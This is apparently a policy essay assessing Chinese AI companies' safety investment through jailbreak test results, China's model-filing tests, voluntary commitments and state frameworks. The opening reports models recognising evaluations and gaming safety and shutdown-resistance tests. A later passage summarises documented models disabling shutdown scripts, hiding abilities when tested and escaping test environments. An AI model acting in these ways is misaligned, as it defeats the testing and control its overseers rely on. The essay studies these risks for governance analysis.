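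The results on shutdown are better evidence of DeepSeek's progress than of a difference between China and the United States. They also depend on the model taking the test for a real situation, and Fangcun cautioned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was in an evaluation. Concordia saw the same in V4 Pro, particularly in tests of shutdown resistance. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a finding by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, that models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai went within a few months from almost never recognising a well-known misalignment test to recognising it nearly as often as US models do. Some of the improvement between model versions could therefore come from models getting better at spotting tests. US models have the same problem, so it doesn't clearly favour either country.

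### Do weak safeguards mean low investment?

The most obvious objection is that testers often remove part of the protection. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters, but it tested the US models with the safeguards the public gets, including any filters the company had added for particular topics. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. It also ran DeepSeek's weights itself in 2025.

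Testing an open-weight model without filters is a fair way to measure its danger, because an attacker can run it that way too. It is less fair as a measure of the developer's spending, because it leaves out money spent on separate filters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

In Concordia's tests, guardrails made V4 Pro more robust against attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test, the gap between R1-0528 and the US models was 86 percentage points. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but gains of that size would have closed between a fifth and just over half of the gap.

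OpenAI's gpt-oss is another reason to doubt that open weights fully explain the results. It is also open-weight, and it was among the US models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, which answered at most 12% of malicious requests according to TechRepublic. A developer can apparently release a model's weights without the model answering almost any malicious request. Someone with the weights can still retrain gpt-oss to stop refusing, so it is not safe from a determined attacker either, but OpenAI had at least made it resist the easiest attacks.

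Differences in capability do not explain the gap either. A weaker model might fail to understand that a disguised request is harmful, but R1-0528 beat gpt-oss on six of eight capability benchmarks in the scores CAISI published with its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation. A company with an older model has also had less time to learn from others, but these two models came out within about ten weeks of each other. Timing matters more for GLM-5.2. CAISI rated its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but compared its safeguards with those of newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Some of that gap could be a delay of a few months rather than a lasting difference in effort.

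The language of a test might also affect its results. Chinese companies train their models to satisfy Chinese regulators, who care most about what the models write in Chinese, while many foreign safety tests are in English. In CAISI's censorship tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. A company could likewise have trained its model to refuse dangerous requests mainly in Chinese, and English tests would then underestimate its safety work. But this would not be much of a defence on frontier risks, since instructions for making a biological weapon are just as dangerous in English. It would suggest that the company was investing more in complying with Chinese regulations than in preventing catastrophes.

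The differences among Chinese companies make it harder to attribute their results to China as a whole. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, and the Future of Life Institute graded Z.ai and Alibaba above Meta and xAI on current harms. Comparisons between the two countries usually use OpenAI and Anthropic to represent the United States. With Meta and xAI instead, the gap would be much smaller and might disappear on some tests.

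These objections do little to weaken the evidence against DeepSeek from 2025. Its models answered nearly every malicious request under simple, well-known attacks, and an American open-weight model of similar capability apparently did not. Lack of money is not a convincing excuse, because teaching a model to refuse openly malicious requests costs very little compared with training the model. DeepSeek probably gave this work a low priority. The evidence against Z.ai is weaker. GLM-5.2 readily answered biology questions, which suggests that Z.ai did less on biological risks than the US companies, but the model's other results are hard to reconcile with outright neglect.

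DeepSeek's later improvement is harder to interpret. V4 Pro became much safer in less than four months in 2026, before the company published its risk management policy in December. DeepSeek may have started to spend much more on safety, or the fixes may have been cheap, in which case it could have made many of them before releasing the April version.

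## Safety work that is required or promised but not published

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must do some safety work first, and it reports the results to the government rather than to the public. Companies and the Chinese state have also promised frontier safety work that no law yet requires.

### What developers must do before launch

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion, as almost any general chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* describes the CAC as the lead authority on AI.

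TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, set out the tests in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a developer goes through these steps:

1. It checks its training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must be acceptable, and software checks at least a tenth of all the data against a 98% threshold.
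2. It compiles at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and three sets of test questions: at least 2,000 general ones, 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The last set includes questions about Chinese history and politics, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything sensitive.
3. It tests the model on a sample from each set. At least 90% of the answers to 1,000 general questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.
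4. It sends a self-assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, along with the keywords and test questions. Officials there can test the service themselves before passing the file to the national CAC.
5. If the CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list.

The list names each service and its company but gives no scores. By the end of 2024 it had 302 entries, so regulators held several hundred safety assessments that outsiders could not read.

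Companies must do some safety work, but the required minimum is modest. If a reviewer needs one minute for each training item and two minutes for each general answer, one person can finish the reading in about 100 hours, or two to three weeks. Companies probably spend much more on cleaning up the data until it passes and on filtering a live service with millions of users.

Nearly all of this is content safety. The general questions cover 31 risks in five categories. Eight fall under "core socialist values", which includes subversion, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the others are mostly about commercial misconduct, individual rights and accuracy. TC260 also tells developers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using models to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass rate for those dangers.

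The pass rates would also be too lenient for frontier safety. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, but even one detailed answer about a biological weapon might be too dangerous to allow. The 2024 document also doesn't set a pass rate for models under jailbreak attacks.

Researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, jailbroke DeepSeek on the company's own website in about five minutes. They asked why a country "so fixated on AI regulation" was behind the United States on such a basic safety issue. Part of the explanation is that the filing tests mostly check how a model answers ordinary questions, so a model can do well on them and still fail under attack.

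The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, including powerful models it uses only internally. They have no specific rules for releasing model weights. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has said that China's frontier AI rules rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". These rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

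### Tests with anonymous results

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs tests that come closer to frontier safety. In July 2025 it rated 15 open-source coding models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. It judged the risk controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

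CAICT published the full results that November, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported. Non-experts got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. Under more advanced attacks, the models rejected fewer than 40% of malicious requests.

CAICT reported most of the results without naming the models. However, only four models were rated below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high. No similar inference is possible for DeepSeek or Z.ai, because all of either company's models could have been among those four.

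These tests are good evidence that some safety results exist which the public cannot properly use, but a state body did the testing, so they are poor evidence that the companies invest in safety. Any private work the three developers had done to prevent their models from writing malware had not yet had much effect.

CAICT noted that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. For example, ChinAI reports that a joint test by CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". CAICT also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

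In February 2026, CAICT released a second version of its benchmark, which adds tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Running all the tests would fill much of the gap in the filing rules. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Another body led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies in July to build a separate benchmark. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It has 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing tests. Chinese officials are therefore still putting new effort into content safety while CAICT moves towards frontier risks.

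### What the companies promised

Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. MiniMax and another start-up, 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

The signatories promised to assess severe risks before deployment and to set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model below those thresholds, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to "provide public transparency" about this work, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They were supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

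Z.ai and MiniMax missed the deadline to publish a framework, as did Mistral. Z.ai has since told the Future of Life Institute that it has a formal process for managing the risks of internal use, so it may be keeping part of its promise on risk assessment while breaking its promise on transparency. MiniMax has disclosed even less.

The AIIA commitments have broader support. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that 17 companies endorsed them in December 2024, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax. Moonshot is not among the eight signatories the report names. In Concordia's summary, the companies promised "rigorous safety and security testing, such as red teaming" and to "boost transparency and enable external oversight". Unlike the Seoul commitments, the AIIA commitments put little emphasis on defining thresholds for severe risk.

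The public evidence of follow-through is uneven.

| AIIA promise | Evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fund dedicated safety teams | Z.ai reports "10+" technical staff. Alibaba divides the work between two teams. DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. |
| Test models rigorously | DeepSeek published R1's safety results eight months after release. SemiAnalysis found results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers. |
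| Protect data, software and hardware | Existing laws on cybersecurity and data already require much of this, so compliance is weak evidence that the promise had any effect. |
| Be more transparent and allow outside oversight | Little before autumn 2026. DeepSeek has since paid for an assessment by Concordia AI and published a summary of its risk policy. |
| Advance frontier safety research | The Future of Life Institute counted four papers from Alibaba by May 2026 and none from DeepSeek or Z.ai. |

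The companies have done worst on research, where regulators and customers were asking for little. They may have done better on testing than the table suggests, because CAICT asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and evaluation datasets by March 2025. Those reports would be strong evidence of safety investment, but CAICT wanted them so that it could compile good practices, and it did not ask the companies to publish them. The commitments also have no binding enforcement.

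In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a second set of commitments, on the safety of AI agents. Signing takes little effort, so this adds little evidence that the companies invest in safety unless they also report what they did about the first set.

### A Chinese standard for frontier safety

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 and updated it to version 2.0 in 2026. Critics can measure Chinese companies against it without facing the objection that they are applying American standards, as they would if they used Anthropic's or OpenAI's policies. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. A developer sets a red line and a lower yellow line as an early warning, then tests the model and chooses safeguards according to where the results fall relative to those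 lines.

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first version to a range of models and published the results in 2025. It found no model over a red line, but it placed most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Chinese regulation therefore does not prevent a developer from publishing frontier safety tests.

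Under this framework, a company should have at least a written threshold and a test result for each major risk, even if it keeps some details private. DeepSeek took a step towards this by referring to the framework's red lines in its December 2026 policy, but such a reference is not a published test result.

### What the state promised

China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit, in November 2023. Its signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said that developers have a particularly strong responsibility to make these models safe, including by testing them, and encouraged "context-appropriate transparency and accountability". The declaration placed no legal duty on any Chinese company.

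In February 2025, Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris AI summit. Unlike its American and British counterparts, it does not test models itself, though some of its members do, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It mainly gives Chinese experts a way to take part in international discussions, so it cannot yet tell foreigners what safety work DeepSeek or Moonshot does before a release.

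TC260's work is more likely to affect developers. The committee published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang et al., 2025) notes that TC260 recognises the misuse of AI to build weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control as risks, and that it calls for guidelines on catastrophic risks. Version 2.0 is not a binding regulation, but it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations, according to Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer's commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

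According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, after drafting it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. In the framework, the committee discusses loss of control in detail, including models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they detected that they were being tested, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems. It also warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that people may not be able to predict or control how fast this happens.

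Binding standards could follow. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group to draft national standards on AI safety. Its chair is the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped write China's main frontier safety framework. By May the group was discussing 16 proposed standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). But TC260's announced priorities for the year, such as agent safety, guardrails and data security, did not specifically include biological weapons.

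On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China still had no national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. Developers would also have to do more to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). This could reveal much of what the filing system now keeps private, but only if companies have to disclose it to the public and not just to regulators.

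### Is the concern sincere?

Scholars disagree about whether Chinese statements on frontier safety reflect real concern or are mainly for show. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest trace CnAISDA to senior Chinese experts who had worried about catastrophic risks for years. That history is the best argument that the concern is real, because people who held a view before it was politically useful probably believe it.

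TC260's willingness to discuss problems with China's own approach is further evidence. In version 3.0 it acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards of open models, and that a developer cannot fix every copy once people have downloaded them. Most leading Chinese companies release open weights, so TC260 would probably have left this out if it were writing only to impress foreigners. Top leaders have also become more explicit. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes a warning about loss of control that Xi Jinping gave in July 2026. MIRI, a US research institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, so it has a reason to look for encouraging statements, but the speech is public.

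The sceptics' best argument is about what the state enforces. Chinese regulators have removed thousands of products that broke their rules, yet the China Media Project could jailbreak DeepSeek in minutes. The rules China introduced or put into effect in 2026 concern agents, companion chatbots, synthetic media and the labelling of AI-generated content, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The Cyberspace Administration of China has not hurried to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that academic debates about AI governance seem to have had limited influence on policy.

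The sceptics are right that the state has so far sacrificed little for frontier safety. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" in the same framework that warns about loss of control. But weak enforcement does not show that the state's concern is insincere. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Officials who believe that could sincerely worry about loss of control and still think they have time to prepare. The state's sincerity is only indirect evidence about the companies, which could go on neglecting frontier safety until someone makes them stop.

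### "Complete passivity"

The FLI Index reviewers' charge of "complete passivity" refers to this kind of waiting. The companies can reasonably reply that binding rules apply to careless developers as well as careful ones, and that a company cannot drop them when a competitor moves ahead. Several hundred services have had to pass safety tests under the filing system, while even Z.ai failed to publish a framework on time under the Seoul commitments. American companies have also weakened some of their voluntary pledges. Serious mandatory tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks before release in China could easily do more for safety than another ten papers from Alibaba, even if nobody outside the government saw the results.

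That defence works for content safety, where the rules contain specific tests and regulators enforce them, but not for frontier safety, where the government has not yet set comparable requirements. If Zhang Linghan is right that the current rules rely on researchers' ethical conduct, the companies are relying on the government to address frontier risks while the government is largely relying on them to do it. Until the government sets binding standards, a developer that does only what the rules require can release a very capable model without testing whether it could help someone build a weapon.
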